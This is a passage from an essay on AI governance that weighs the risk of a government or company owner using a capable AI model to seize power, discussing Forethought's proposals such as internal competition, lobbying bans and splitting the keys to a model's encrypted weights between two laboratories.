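Private custody has a version of the same problem. DeepSeek's founder probably controls about nine-tenths of the company's votes, and no election or court appointed him. But a company has competitors and doesn't normally have an army. Forethought suggests keeping some competition inside a government project by letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. It also suggests barring the project from lobbying or investing in the media. However, a government can abandon such rules later, and Forethought had not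 seen a plan that looked strong enough.

How much this objection matters depends on the model. One that only designs molecules would be little help in running a coup, though its owner could threaten people with what it designed. One that could also write software, plan operations and replace disloyal officials would be far more useful. A government could split the keys to such a model's encrypted weights between two laboratories, just as no officer can launch a nuclear weapon alone. That would stop a rogue director, but not a president or a Party leader who could give orders to both laboratories.
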